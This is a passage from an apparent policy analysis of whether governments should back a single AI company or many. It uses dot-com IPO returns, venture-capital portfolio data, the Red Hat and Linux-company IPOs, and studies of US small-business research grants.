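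| 2002 | 66 | 3.1 | +68.6% | +29.6% |

Each row assumes an investor who bought all of that year's new companies, so a lack of diversification cannot explain the losses. An investor who bought all 476 in 1999 lost almost half the money, while one who bought all 66 in 2002 made a large profit. Investing early did not guarantee a good result on the stock market either. Equal stakes in the 1996 companies made a profit but earned far less than the market as a whole.

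A few large winners raised average returns even in the good years. Yahoo rose by 3,589.8% in the three years after its first trading day in April 1996. Without it, the average three-year return for the 677 companies that went public that year would have been 19.9% instead of 25.2%.

Technology companies did worst in the crash. Ritter's averages with and without 1999 and 2000 imply that equal stakes in all 631 technology companies that went public in those two years lost about 66% over three years. The market lost about 21% over the same periods. Investors who got shares at the offer price lost about 49%. A single company would have had to return about 280 times its price within three years to bring the 631 stakes up to the market's return. Yahoo returned 37 times its price in a much better period.

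Venture capitalists made some of their gains at the expense of public investors. Shares in venture-backed companies that went public in 1999 and 2000 fell by an average of 62.3% over three years, compared with 38.6% for companies without venture backing. A venture fund that sold its shares soon after an IPO got the high price, and the buyers bore the later losses.

### A basket with and without Amazon

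Amazon went public in May 1997 at $18 a share, which valued it at $438 million, according to InvestorPlace's *AMZN*. Adjusted for later share splits, that price is $1.50. Elfenbein's *Amazon Makes New All-Time High* (2010) reports that the shares climbed to $113 in late 1999 and fell to $5.51 in 2001, a loss of about 95% for anyone who bought at the peak. Investors who bought at the offering price still had more than three and a half times their original stake at the 2001 low.

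Amazon's highest closing price of the boom was $106.69, on 10 December 1999. The shares did not close above that price until 23 October 2009, as Elfenbein notes in *Amazon Hits New High* (2009). By 30 November 2009 they had reached $135.25, which was 90 times the IPO price but only 1.27 times the 1999 high.

These prices let us separate the effect of owning the winner from the effect of the price paid. Suppose an investor puts equal amounts into Amazon and nine other internet companies, and the other nine end up worth half of what the investor paid. The average IPO of 1999 had lost roughly half its value after three years, but this assumption is harsh on the companies of 1997. The alternative investment is the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

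| Value on 30 November 2009 | Ten companies including Amazon | Ten companies without Amazon | S&P 500, before dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought at Amazon's IPO price, May 1997 | 9.5x | 0.5x | 1.3x |
| Bought at the closing high, December 1999 | 0.58x | 0.5x | 0.77x |

At its 1997 price, Amazon could have lifted a basket of about 110 companies to the return of the S&P 500, so almost nothing else about the basket mattered. By December 1999, Amazon's price had risen so far that it could have done this only for a basket of two. An investor who bought it then alongside nine other companies could still have done worse than the index.

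The number of companies an investor buys also affects the chance of owning Amazon. There were 174 technology IPOs in 1997. An investor who picked ten at random had about a 6% chance of including Amazon, and one who picked fifty had about a 29% chance. Buying all 174 guaranteed a stake in Amazon, but each stake would have been so small that, on the same assumptions, the whole basket would in 2009 have been worth only about 1.0 times the original investment.

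Holding on for longer would have recovered some of the losses. TickerLeague's *Historical return extremes for Amazon (AMZN) from 1997 to 2026* puts the rise since the IPO at 243,525%, to about 2,436 times the first closing price. By that measure, even shares bought at the December 1999 high were worth about 45 times their purchase price. If an investor had put equal amounts into Amazon and nine other companies that day, the ten stakes would now be worth at least 4.5 times their cost, a return of about 6% a year, even if the other nine had become worthless.

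The 631 technology companies of 1999 and 2000 also included the chip designer Nvidia, which went public in January 1999 and has since risen more than a thousandfold. A thousandfold gain on one of 631 equal stakes repays the whole portfolio about 1.6 times. The three-year figures therefore understate the return for an investor who never sells. But that investor would have had to hold the shares through more than a decade of poor results without knowing that Nvidia's gain would make up for them, and few public programmes get that long before they are closed.

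### Spreading purchases over time

An investor who buys shares in every new company invests the most when the most companies go public, which tends to be when prices are high. Of the 2,436 companies in the table of IPOs from 1996 to 2002, 856 went public in 1999 and 2000. Equal investments in all 2,436 would have gained about 5% on average over three years.

If the investor had spent the same total each year and divided it among that year's companies, the average gain would have been about 12%. The market gained about 21% on the same yearly schedule, so new companies were not a good buy for the public under either method. Still, fixing the yearly budget more than doubled the gain without any skill at choosing companies or predicting the crash, partly because it put as much money into the 146 companies of 2001 and 2002 as into the 856 of the two years before. A government could follow the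 same rule, but it would have to keep investing just after its earlier purchases had collapsed in value, when most private investors had stopped.

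## What do venture-capital portfolios show?

The dot-com figures cover a single boom and depend heavily on the year of purchase. Venture-capital records cover several decades of good and bad markets. They also track companies from their first outside funding, when $1 million buys a meaningful stake and an investor can afford to back many companies.

### How single investments turn out

*Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) reports the results of more than 21,000 financings from 2004 to 2013. They were compiled by Correlation Ventures, an investment firm that uses a statistical model to choose which venture deals to join. About 65% of the financings lost money, 25% returned one to five times the investment, 6% returned five to ten times and 4% returned ten times or more. Venture capitalists, including Levine, had usually described a successful portfolio as one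 third failures, one third companies that return the money invested and one third good results.

When Correlation later repeated its analysis, it found that almost two thirds of financings in the previous decade had lost money and fewer than 4% had returned 10x, although markets had been strong (Levine, 2019, *The Markets Are Great ... but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much*).

Levine applied the earlier averages to a $100 million fund with 20 companies. The fund would get back about $206 million before fees, or roughly 10% a year. Almost $100 million of that would come from big winners, which make up 4% of investments, or an average of 0.8 companies per fund. A real fund can only have a whole number of big winners, so it will do either much better or much worse than this. If each investment had an independent 4% chance of returning 10x, 44% of 20-company funds would have no big winner.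 That share falls to 13% with 50 companies and to just under 5% with 74.

Correlation counted financings rather than companies, so a company that raised money five times appears five times, and the results of early and late investors are mixed together. Its figures also don't show how many losing investments lost everything. Hall and Woodward's *The Incentives to Start New Companies* (2007) covers most American venture-funded companies from 1987 to 2005 and finds that the majority closed without returning any cash to their owners. Carta's *The Median VC Fund Should Not Be Expected to Beat the S&P* reports similar results for recent start-ups. About 40–45% of those that raise seed money reach the next major round, and at least half probably end up worth nothing.

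Horsley Bridge, which invests in venture funds rather than directly in companies, has a longer record. It gave its data to Chris Dixon of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. His *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital* (2015) reports that about 6% of the investments produced about 60% of the total returns. According to *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns* (Koh and Othman, 2020), the record covers more than 7,000 investments from 1985 to 2014, and the 6% are those that returned at least 10x.

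Those winners received only 4.5% of the money. The average winner got a quarter less than the average investment, perhaps partly because the highest multiples come from small early rounds. Investing equal amounts in every company would have put a third more into the winners. The 95.5% that went to the other companies produced 40% of the proceeds, so unless the whole pool returned more than about 2.4x, those companies lost money for investors overall.

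Horsley Bridge's data leave out the funds it chose not to back, so they probably describe better-than-average managers. The data are also anonymous totals, so they are hard for outsiders to check.

### What owning everything would have earned

Hall and Woodward also estimated what outside investors in venture funds earned as a group, after fees. These investors earned considerably more than investors in listed shares, but most of the difference was a reward for taking more risk. Venture investments rose and fell about 1.7 times as much as the stock market, and owning more start-ups does not remove that risk. After allowing for it, Hall and Woodward estimated the extra return at about 2% a year, which could be due to chance. A very broad portfolio would therefore have earned a fair return for its risk, and perhaps a little more.

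Hall and Woodward's figures for founders show how much less a stake can be worth to someone who holds only one company. Founders received an average of $9 million from each company that attracted venture funding, mostly because of a small chance of a huge success. Under a standard assumption about how much people dislike risk, Hall and Woodward calculate that a founder would have sold the whole stake for about $900,000 when the venture money first came in, because it is usually most of what the founder owns. A government can treat one failed investment as a minor loss, so it has much less reason to accept such a discount, unless most of its AI programme depends on one company.

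### Do investors with more companies earn more?

Koh and Othman examined whether investors who held more companies earned higher returns, using the accounts of 10,665 investors on AngelList. They counted every company an investor held, whether through a single deal or a small fund, and excluded portfolios less than about a year old. Each additional company was associated with a median annualised return 0.09 percentage points higher and a mean 0.069 points higher. By these estimates, the median return for investors with 100 companies was nearly nine points a year higher than for investors with one, and the mean was nearly seven points higher.

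| Dividing line | Median annualised return, this many companies or fewer | Median annualised return, more companies | Share of investors at or below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 companies | 0.0% | 9.1% | 61% |
| 10 companies | 1.0% | 9.3% | 69% |
| 25 companies | 2.0% | 11.1% | 81% |
| 50 companies | 2.9% | 11.9% | 87% |
| 100 companies | 4.1% | 11.5% | 93% |

Almost 90% of investors who backed at least 90 companies were ahead after fees, compared with fewer than half of those who backed three or fewer. But the gains from backing more companies seem to level off, as the typical investor with more than 100 companies did no better than the typical investor with more than 50.

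The higher median is expected, since small portfolios usually miss the big winners, but spreading money at random should not raise the mean. Koh and Othman take the higher mean as evidence for a power law with α below 2, though they concede that good investors may simply have more money, make more investments and choose them better. The investors were not randomly assigned portfolio sizes, so the data cannot separate the two explanations. The number of companies accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in returns, even after the researchers grouped investors by portfolio size, which averaged out many individual differences.

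The returns were largely unrealized. AngelList generally valued a company at the price of its latest funding round, and usually kept it at its original cost if there had been no new round. An investor whose two companies had raised nothing since the purchase would therefore show a return of about 0%, even if both were close to failure. This rule may explain why the median return for the smallest portfolios is exactly zero, and it means the true gap between small and large portfolios could be wider or narrower than the table shows.

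AngelList has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a broad fund, the Access Fund. Koh and Othman report that the typical investor in this fund beat the typical investor outside it by 1.5 to 11.1 points a year, depending on the year they started. The comparison is weak evidence for indexing because a committee of three well-known investors chose what the fund bought, and the usual minimum investment of $125,000 kept out most people with little money.

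Good investors may hold more companies, so larger portfolios could do better because of skill rather than diversification. Comparing randomly drawn portfolios avoids this problem. Othman drew thousands of random ten-company portfolios from 1,808 early-stage deals. Investing in every company beat 66% of them before fees and 74% after deducting the usual fees for each approach. The luckiest of 50,000 random portfolios returned about 19 times the money invested.

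The gap is much narrower than in Othman's earlier seed-stage simulations, where the index beat over 90% of pickers. According to the Kauffman Fellows interview, AngelList left these simulations out of its published paper, so readers cannot check how much skill the pickers had. The 66% result deserves more weight because it comes from actual deals, although many of those also had only paper values.

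### Where broad buying stops working

The case for backing many companies is strongest at the seed stage. Othman found that start-ups' growth drops in the second year after their first funding and keeps falling. A seed investor gets the fastest years of growth and the longest time for it to compound. Someone who buys just before an IPO gets neither, so is less likely to earn a multiple large enough to cover many failures.

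*Are “Consensus” Seed Rounds Better?* (Othman, 2025) argues that adding more seed-stage companies no longer raises the average return below a certain point in an investor's ranking, which Othman calls the "credible deal threshold". As the investor works down the list from best to worst, the price of a stake falls, but the chance of a huge success falls faster. AngelList published his follow-up article, *The Impossibility of “Indexing” Seed*, in September 2026.

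In the 2025 article, Othman also tested whether price can identify the winners, sorting more than 6,000 first funding rounds from 2015 to 2021 into ten groups by the company's valuation. By November 2025, 42.2% of the most expensive tenth had risen in value by at least 10%, compared with 29.4% of the cheapest tenth. But the share of companies that had returned 10x or more showed no pattern by price. The most expensive group ranked fifth of the ten, and the cheapest ranked sixth.

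Othman concludes that expensive start-ups may be much better companies without being much better investments, because founders charge investors for most of those advantages. A government that mainly wants a capable domestic company could reasonably pay the higher price even though its financial return would be no better. But it still would not know which expensive companies would become very large.

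PitchBook, a data firm, had reported that the most expensive seed rounds did far better than the rest. Othman objects that PitchBook often learns about a seed round only after the company has become successful, so many unsuccessful companies never enter its records. AngelList records deals when they happen, which removes this bias, but it covers only deals made through its own platform.

### Do the best funds choose better?

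In the Horsley Bridge data, good funds lost money on fewer of their investments than bad funds did, but great funds lost money more often than good ones. Great funds made up for it with much larger successes. Their investments that returned more than 10x averaged almost 70x, compared with around 20x in good funds. Dixon compares great funds to the baseball player Babe Ruth, who often struck out because he swung hard at every ball.

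This pattern fits the idea that great investors take bolder risks, but it does not prove that they choose well. Dixon sorted the funds by their final results. Even if every manager had picked companies at random, the funds that happened to own a 70x company would have ended up at the top, so the top funds would still have had larger winners.

Returns on more recent funds are also very uneven. Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* uses data from 2,906 funds that keep their records with the company. Among funds that began in 2017, the median was worth 1.89 times the money its investors had paid in by the end of 2025. A fund needed a multiple of 2.53 to be in the top quarter and 4.08 to be in the top tenth, so the second gap was more than twice as large as the gap between the median and the top quarter. An investor who picks one fund manager therefore faces a similar problem to one who picks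 a single company, though a milder one. About 89% of the funds managed less than $100 million. Much of the value was still in unsold shares, so these rankings could change.

A better test of skill is whether the same managers succeed again. Kaplan and Schoar, in *Private Equity Performance*, found that they often do, although the average fund earned only about as much as the S&P 500 after fees. Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues (2020), in *Has Persistence Persisted in Private Equity?*, confirmed the pattern for venture funds. It held even when they used only the information available while the manager was raising the next fund, usually years before the previous one ended. Among buyout funds, which buy established companies, a previous fund's ranking in the top quarter was no longer a good guide to how the next would perform.

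The investment platform Moonfare gives figures from the 2023 version of that study, based on 765 funds. When a venture fund was in the top quarter, the manager's next fund was also in the top quarter 45.1% of the time and above the median 68.7% of the time. Luck alone would give 25% and 50%. The managers' odds were good by the standards of finance, but their next fund still missed the top quarter more than half the time.

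Knicker and colleagues compared real portfolios with random ones and found much less sign of skill. Even the top-ranked investors did no better than the best of an equally large group would do by luck alone. But Harris and colleagues used cash flows instead of funding rounds, and the comparison with random portfolios did not count choosing good industries as skill. The studies of repeated success are therefore the better guide to what investors in a fund can expect, but they do not show why some managers keep succeeding.

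### The best companies choose their investors

One possible reason is access to the start-ups that many investors want. These start-ups can choose whose money to take, and they have good reason to prefer an investor whose name will impress future employees and customers. A manager with one famous success may therefore get to invest in better companies next time without being any better at judging them.

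Othman (2025), in *The Truth About Check Sizing*, found some evidence for this in more than 15,000 seed investments. He compared each investment with the same manager's median investment that year. Investments of less than half the median did best, returning on average 1.17 times as much as those of typical size. Investments of more than twice the median did only 1% better than typical ones. Managers told Othman that they usually invested a small amount because other investors had crowded them out, and rarely because they had doubts. This may explain why the small investments did best, even though managers would be expected to put the most money into the most promising companies.

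A large investment can be a bad sign for the same reason. If a company lets one investor put in as much money as that investor wants, others may have looked at the company and declined. Their lack of interest then roughly cancels out the investor's enthusiasm as evidence of the company's quality.

Othman also tested whether individual managers know when to invest more. For each of 56 managers, he shuffled the amounts invested among the chosen companies 1,000 times and compared the results with the real portfolio. Only three managers ranked above the 60th percentile both before and after 2020, fewer than the nine or so expected by chance. Seed investors therefore gained no reliable advantage from putting more money into their favourites, even among companies they had already studied and chosen.

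Investing in sought-after companies has also become expensive. Walker (2026), in *The Hottest Part of Seed Is a Great Way to Lose Money*, reports that the median valuation among the top 5% of seed rounds rose from $62 million to $174 million in a year. Ignoring dilution, an investor who bought in at the old median would earn 10x if the company's valuation reached $620 million. At the new median, it would have to reach $1.74 billion. But small investors can still afford most seed deals. About 60% of seed rounds in 2025 raised less than $5 million, according to Walker (2026), in *Can Small VC Funds Lead Competitive Seed Rounds Today*.

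### What carries over to a government

A government that buys seed stakes should plan for dozens of companies. At Correlation's success rate, a programme with ten companies would have about a two in three chance of having no investment that returns 10x. A fund with twice the average success rate and 20 companies has about a 19% chance of having none, almost the same as an average fund with 40 companies. Officials who can choose well also gain from holding more companies. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers*, the selective portfolio's lead over the average one in expected unicorns grew as both portfolios became larger.

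Access to good companies is likely to be a bigger obstacle for a ministry than for an established fund. Othman gives the example of an investor known for consumer companies who moves into climate technology. The climate companies that approach this investor may be those that better-known climate investors have already turned down. A new public AI fund would be in the same position, so many of the companies it is offered could fall below the credible threshold.

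The state could get around this by investing a small, fixed amount alongside experienced private investors, on the same terms. A popular company can more easily make room for a small stake than a large one, and officials would not have to rank the companies themselves. But the state would mostly help companies that could have raised the money anyway.

The state could also invest through fund managers with good records. But Kaplan and Schoar found that top funds grow proportionally less than average ones when they raise new money, so a new investor may struggle to get into them. Managers also charge fees, which in the period Hall and Woodward studied were typically almost 3% of the invested money each year plus 20–25% of the profits.

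Whether it backs one AI company or many, the state will wait a long time to learn whether it chose well. According to AngelList, funds that began between 2017 and 2020 typically show returns above 15% a year, while those from 2021 to 2023 show about 3%. Some of that gap reflects age, because young funds pay fees before their companies have had time to grow, but the older funds also bought before the high prices of 2021. A minister who started a fund in 2021 could therefore look like a worse investor than a predecessor who followed the same rules.

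None of this evidence on breadth covers investments in companies that are already enormous. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a new investor would make 10x only if the company became worth more than $8.5 trillion. A government that spread its money over several frontier developers at such prices would lose less if one failed, but it could not count on one huge winner to cover its losses on the others.

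## What does Red Hat show?

Red Hat, an American software company, gave away its main product, yet IBM bought it for about $34 billion in 2019. Its success can be used to argue for backing one company or many. A government that picked Red Hat early would have made a large profit, but one that invested in every similar company would have owned part of Red Hat too. Four other companies built on the same free software went public within eight months of Red Hat, so both claims can be checked against share prices from the time.

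### What customers paid for

Red Hat sold a version of Linux, an operating system, which is the software that lets a computer's hardware and programs work together. Linux is open source, so anyone may read, copy, change and pass on its code. Red Hat's *Form 10-K* (2000), an annual report to the American securities regulator, describes how thousands of developers around the world improved Linux and how Red Hat published its own improvements too. A rival could therefore copy the whole product and sell it for less, but not under the Red Hat name. In 2002 Red Hat told investors that its trademarks were its most valuable intellectual property.

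At first Red Hat mostly sold packaged copies of Linux. In the year to February 1999 it took in $10 million from software and only $777,000 from services, according to *Red Hat's IPO filing*, a summary on the news site Linux Weekly News. Buyers could have downloaded the software for free, but they paid for convenience. Red Hat tested more than 700 packages and combined them into one system that was easy to install, and from 1999 it added a short period of phone and email support. Among the risks to investors, it listed that faster internet connections would lead more people to download Linux and fewer to buy it.

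In 2002 Red Hat launched a sturdier product, Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which large companies rented by annual subscription for each server. Subscribers got updates, support, and a version of Linux that other suppliers had promised to support. Red Hat's *Form 10-K* (2003) names Oracle and IBM among the software suppliers and Dell and HP among the hardware suppliers. A company that ran an Oracle database on a free copy of Linux would have had to check for itself whether the two still worked together after each change. A subscriber could leave much of that work to Red Hat and its partners.

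### From the IPO to IBM

Red Hat began in March 1993 as ACC Corp. and took the Red Hat name two years later. Shortly before the IPO, its co-founders Bob Young and Marc Ewing each owned 15.1%. Frank Batten Jr., chairman of a media company, owned 25%, and two venture firms, Greylock and Benchmark, together held 24.2%. IBM, Compaq, Novell and Oracle had also bought small stakes, which Red Hat (1999) announced in March of that year.

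On 11 August 1999, Red Hat and its banks sold 6 million shares to the public at $14 each, the price given in Linux Today's *Red Hat, Inc. Initial Public Offering of 6,000,000 Shares*. The shares closed that day at $52.06. By 20 December the company was worth $17.6 billion, as Internet News' *I Wouldn't Look Down If I Were You* reported, or about 700 times the $25.1 million of revenue expected for the year. The median for that year's technology IPOs was 43 times sales. Red Hat did not pass $1 billion in annual revenue until 2012, and its December 1999 market value was 17.6 times even that amount.

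The shares peaked that month at $151.31, adjusted for a later split. By late March 2000 they had lost 63% of that, yet the company was still valued at 193 times its annual revenue, according to CNNMoney's *Red Hat 4Q loss narrows* (2000). They fell to their low of $3.02 in autumn 2001, 98% below the peak. But revenue grew over roughly the same period, from $42.4 million in the year to February 2000 to $80.8 million the next year, before slipping to $78.9 million the year after.

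The bubble probably helped Red Hat survive the crash. Early in 2000 the company sold 2.75 million new shares at $95 each, raising about $261 million before fees, roughly three times what it had raised in its IPO. A year later it still had $303 million in cash and investments, according to Red Hat (2001). The investors who bought at $95 funded the years in which the company developed its subscription product. Those who held their shares until 2019 doubled their money, about the same as the S&P 500's return before dividends.

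In March 2000, IBM registered to sell 750,000 Red Hat shares, according to *Red Hat's red-hot shares doff their sky-high prices*, a magazine report from that year. The shares were worth about $42 million at the late-March price. On 9 July 2019, IBM (2019) announced that it had bought all of Red Hat's shares for $190 each in cash. At that price, the same 750,000 shares would have cost IBM $142.5 million.

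### What three buyers earned

Red Hat's earlier share prices need adjusting for a stock split before they can be compared with IBM's $190. In January 2000 Red Hat gave shareholders a second share for each one they held, on terms described in CNNMoney's *Red Hat 3Q loss 5 cents* (1999). The offer price of $14 therefore becomes $7, and the first-day close of $52.06 becomes $26.03. The peak of $151.31 already reflects the split. Red Hat's later filings list 13.8 million IPO shares, twice the 6.9 million that the banks sold at $14 after using their option on extra shares, which confirms the adjustment.

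| Buyer | Adjusted price | $1,000 stake at the 2001 low | Return multiple in 2019 | Annualised return | S&P 500 before dividends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the offer price, August 1999 | $7.00 | $431 | 27.1x | 18.0% | 2.2x, or 4.2% a year |
| At the first day's close, August 1999 | $26.03 | $116 | 7.3x | 10.5% | 2.2x, or 4.2% a year |
| At the peak, December 1999 | $151.31 | $20 | 1.3x | 1.2% | 2.1x, or 3.8% a year |

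The index levels come from the University of Florida's *Big IPO Runups of 1975-2025, as of June 13, 2025* (2025), which gives the S&P 500's close on the day of each listed IPO. The last close it gives before IBM bought Red Hat is from 27 June 2019, twelve days before the purchase. If dividends added 2% a year, the index returned about 3.3x from August 1999. Someone who bought Red Hat shares on the first day did more than twice as well as the index, while someone who bought at the peak did less than half as well.

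Few outsiders could buy at $14, so the first-day close is a fairer test of what a government could have earned. At that close, Red Hat's 66.8 million shares were worth about $3.5 billion. The company's value rose almost tenfold by 2019, but each share rose only 7.3-fold because of dilution.

A government that put $10 million into Red Hat at the first day's close would have held shares worth $1.16 million two years later. Ministers would have had to defend the investment without knowing whether the price would recover. In 2000, partway through the fall, Young told shareholders that building a great technology company would take 20 years and that they should ask him about the price in five, according to Linux Today's *Red Hat boss looks through rose coloured glasses*. IBM bought Red Hat one month short of 20 years after the IPO, so his estimate was good. But the chairman of a doomed company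 could have given the same answer, and Young had sold 321,502 of his own shares in the offering at $95.

### The other four Linux companies

An investor who wanted to back Linux without choosing one company could have bought shares in Red Hat and four other newly listed companies. Caldera Systems sold its own version of Linux in competition with Red Hat. Cobalt Networks sold what CNNfn's *Cobalt IPO rockets* (1999) calls server appliances, and VA Linux sold servers and other computers that ran Linux. Andover.net owned websites for programmers, including the news site Slashdot.

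| Company | First day of trading | Offer price | First-day close | First-day gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat | 11 August 1999 | $14 | $52.06 | 272% |
| Cobalt Networks | 5 November 1999 | $22 | $128.13 | 482% |
| Andover.net | 8 December 1999 | $18 | $63.38 | 252% |
| VA Linux | 9 December 1999 | $30 | $239.25 | 698% |
| Caldera Systems | 21 March 2000 | $14 | $29.44 | 110% |

VA Linux caused the most excitement. Its shares opened at $299, and Renaissance Capital's *VA Linux opens at $299* (1999) noted that any close above $212 would be the largest first-day gain on record. Thirteen months later the shares cost $7.12, as Linux Weekly News reported in *Linux and Business*. In 2001 the company stopped selling computers and turned to software for programmers. Tech Monitor reported that the company had revenue of $16.0 million in its last quarter in the old business and forecast $3 million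 to $4 million for the next quarter.

VA Linux eventually became Geeknet, which the video-game retailer GameStop bought in July 2015 for $20 a share (GameStop, 2015). That price can't be compared directly with the first-day close of $239.25, because the number of shares had changed, but total values can be compared. GameStop reported that 5.92 million shares made up 86.39% of the total, so all of Geeknet cost about $137 million. VA Linux had raised $132 million in its IPO alone, and the shares sold in that IPO were worth $1.05 billion at the first day's close. Even if those shares had been the entire company, anyone who bought them at that closing price would have got back only 13 cents on the dollar, and they were only part of it.

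In June 2000 VA Linux Systems took over Andover.net, giving 0.425 of a VA Linux share for each Andover.net share (VA Linux Systems, 2000). By January 2001 that 0.425 of a share was worth about $3, or 5% of Andover.net's first-day closing price. An investor who had bought shares in five companies to spread the risk now had two of those stakes in one struggling business.

Sun Microsystems, a larger computer maker, bought Cobalt at the end of 2000. Caldera later took the name SCO Group and filed for bankruptcy in 2007.

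The simplest way to value the basket is to assume the same amount was invested in each company, Red Hat was held until 2019 and the other four became worthless. This gives a minimum value because it undervalues Cobalt, whose owners received shares in Sun. If they had recovered half of the first-day price, the basket's multiple would rise by only 0.1.

| Return multiple by mid-2019 | Bought at the offer price | Bought at the first day's close |
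|---|---|---|
| Red Hat alone | 27.1x | 7.3x |
| Equal stakes in all five, other four worth nothing | 5.4x | 1.5x |
| S&P 500 from the same five dates, before dividends | 2.1x | 2.1x |

For an investor who bought at the offer price, Red Hat's gain alone was more than enough for the five-company basket to match the index. It would have been enough for a basket of twelve, even if the other companies had become worthless. For an investor who bought at the first day's close, it would have been enough for a basket of only three. For the five-company basket to match the index from that price, the other four companies would have had to keep about 80% of their value on average. VA Linux and Andover.net lost nearly everything and Caldera went bankrupt, so Cobalt alone would have had to return about three times its first-day price. That is hard to believe, because Cobalt sold itself thirteen months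 after its IPO, in the middle of a crash.

Most of the gain for investors who bought at the offer price came on the first day of trading. An investor who received shares in all five companies at that price, and sold each at the end of its first day, would have made 4.6 times their money. Holding the shares until 2019 would have made at least 5.4 times.

The basket lagged the market even though Linux succeeded. In 1999 Linux made up 24.6% of new server operating systems shipped, according to the research firm IDC, and by 2000 it ran about a third of websites. An investor who was right about Linux could still lose money on most of the companies selling it, partly because so many users paid nothing. The basket also leaves out companies that stayed private. Linux Weekly News named SuSE and TurboLinux among the sellers of Linux in 1999, but investors couldn't buy shares in either on the American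 stock market.

### Could an official have picked Red Hat?

IDC credited Red Hat with 55% of new shipments of Linux server systems in the United States in 1998. An official who picked the leading Linux seller in 1999 would therefore have chosen correctly.

It was much less clear that the lead would last. Red Hat told investors that barriers to entry were minimal and that a new rival could quickly win a large share of the market. It also warned that nobody had yet proved that open source could support a business. Some investors doubted that it could take many customers from Microsoft, because companies had spent too much on Windows to switch.

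Red Hat's own plan was also a poor guide to its future business. The first item in its strategy for the IPO was to turn its website into the main online destination for open-source users. In the year to February 2000, the website brought in $1.3 million, about 3% of revenue. The per-server subscriptions that later defined the business were not yet on sale. An official who studied the plan in 1999 would have spent much of the time assessing a website business that never became important, and might have backed Red Hat because of it.

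Waiting would have made the choice easier and, in this case, the shares cheaper. Plotkin (2001), in *Red Hat*, reported for CNBC.com that by March 2001 Sun had bought Cobalt, VA Linux had absorbed Andover.net, and analysts saw slow but steady progress at Red Hat. Over the next three months, Red Hat's shares never rose above $6.78, less than the adjusted offer price. Anyone who bought then and held until 2019 made at least 28 times their money, or about 20% a year. The crash had pulled down Red Hat's price along with the others', so investors had not bid up the survivor. A government could hardly plan on a crash doing this, but one with money left afterward could take advantage of the lower prices.

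Red Hat is also an example chosen in hindsight. People study it because it won, which makes its early market share, brand and patient founder look like signs that anyone could have read. If it had failed, its minimal barriers to entry and free product would have looked just as telling. One winner among five companies can't show which of these signs were useful.

Red Hat also succeeded with private money. Wealthy individuals, venture firms, technology companies and its founders supplied the early funding, and stock-market investors supplied the rest. No government chose it from a list of candidates, so its history doesn't show whether a state can pick a winner.

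### Can anyone repeat it?

As Red Hat's revenue grew, many founders rushed to build open-source alternatives to every kind of commercial software and sell support for them. Peter Levine (2014), in *Why There Will Never Be Another Red Hat*, judged that almost all of these start-ups had failed as businesses. Levine had run one of them, XenSource, and was by then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. (He is not the Levine who reported Correlation Ventures' figures.)

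He blames their business model. A company that charges only for support earns a fraction of what it could by selling licences. It then can't spend enough on improving its product, which stays close to the free version, so customers have little reason to pay more. He compares Red Hat's business to selling a slightly better version of a road that is already good enough for most drivers.

Success can make the problem worse. Levine says every major software and hardware company used XenSource's code, but almost none of the resulting revenue reached XenSource. An open-source company also shares control of its product with outside developers, and a rival may take the code in a different direction. After some 20 years of the support model, Levine could find only one listed, independent company, Red Hat, that had used it to build a real alternative to commercial software.

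That test is demanding because an acquired company counts as a failure even if its investors made a good profit. Levine himself calls XenSource's sale lucky. Red Hat has failed the test since 2019, when it stopped being independent and its shareholders received $34 billion. Andy Updegrove replied in *A Formula for Launching the RedHats of the Future* (2014) that Levine had made a reasonable case but was only partly right.

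Levine did not think open source itself was a bad investment, and he advised founders to combine free components with something of their own and sell the result as an online service, as Amazon and the code-hosting company GitHub did. Linux Today's *The almighty $1 billion has lost its open source value* argues similarly that companies that use open source can make a great deal of money, but that no company besides Red Hat will make $1 billion a year from support. *The Open Source CIO* (Kelly, Levine and Rush, 2020) called online services the dominant model and discussed how Red Hat was adapting to it. It comes from a venture firm that backs such companies, and Levine was assessing his own prediction, so it is better evidence of where investors were putting their money than of what they earned.

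A government trying to find the next Red Hat in the 2000s would probably have looked for similar companies. Buying stakes in dozens of start-ups that sold support for free software would have been close to making a single bet, as it was with the internet companies that tried to get big fast. Levine gives a reason why most of these start-ups would have failed together.

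## How well have governments done by picking companies and by funding rivals?

Governments have chosen and funded thousands of young companies. Most of these programmes didn't keep the records needed to tell good judgement from luck. The US Department of Energy did, because it ranked the firms that applied for its small-business grants and kept records on both the winners and the losers.

### Could officials tell which companies would succeed?

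The grants come from the Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which American federal agencies spend a fixed share of their research budgets on small firms. In 2013 the first grant was worth up to $150,000, for about nine months of work to show that an idea was feasible. Winners could then apply for a second grant of up to $1 million. The government took no shares in the firms in return for either grant.

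Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, used officials' rankings of grant applicants to measure what the money achieved. Each competition covered a narrow subject, such as solar-powered desalination, and had about ten applicants and one or two winners. Officials ranked the applicants without knowing how many would get money, because a separate office decided that. A firm ranked second could therefore win in one competition and lose in another for reasons unrelated to its quality. Comparing firms just above the cut-off with firms just below it, a method called regression discontinuity design, is close to comparing the winners and losers of a lottery.

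Howell's *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), an earlier version of the study, covers 7,436 firms that applied between 1983 and 2013, though the rankings begin only in 1995. A first grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital, from 10% to 19%, and most of the effect came within two years. It also raised the firm's chance of having any revenue, from 52% to 63%. At $150,000 per grant, the government spent about $1.7 million for each additional company that attracted venture investors.

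The officials' rankings had no value as forecasts. In competitions with one award, the firm ranked first later did much better than the firm ranked second. With two awards, the top two did equally well and the third fell behind, so the gap in both cases was between firms that received money and firms that did not. If officials had been recognising better companies, the first should have beaten the second even when both received awards.

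But officials ranked only the applications they considered fit to fund, so they may have been good at rejecting hopeless ones. The comparisons with random portfolios also don't rule out that venture capitalists had this skill.

Santoleri and co-authors used the same method on European Union grants to small firms and also found large benefits. Firms that received an official mark of quality but no money did not improve their performance. A government that hopes private investors will follow its judgement should therefore not expect much from its endorsement alone.

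Neither result shows that the grants increased total investment. Howell found no sign that winners took venture money from losing applicants, since the effect was about as large when competing firms came from the same city as when they came from different ones. She could not test whether winners took money from companies that never applied.

### Why the second grant did so little

The second grant was almost seven times as large as the first, but Howell found no reliable effect on later venture funding. The firms' own choices partly explain this.

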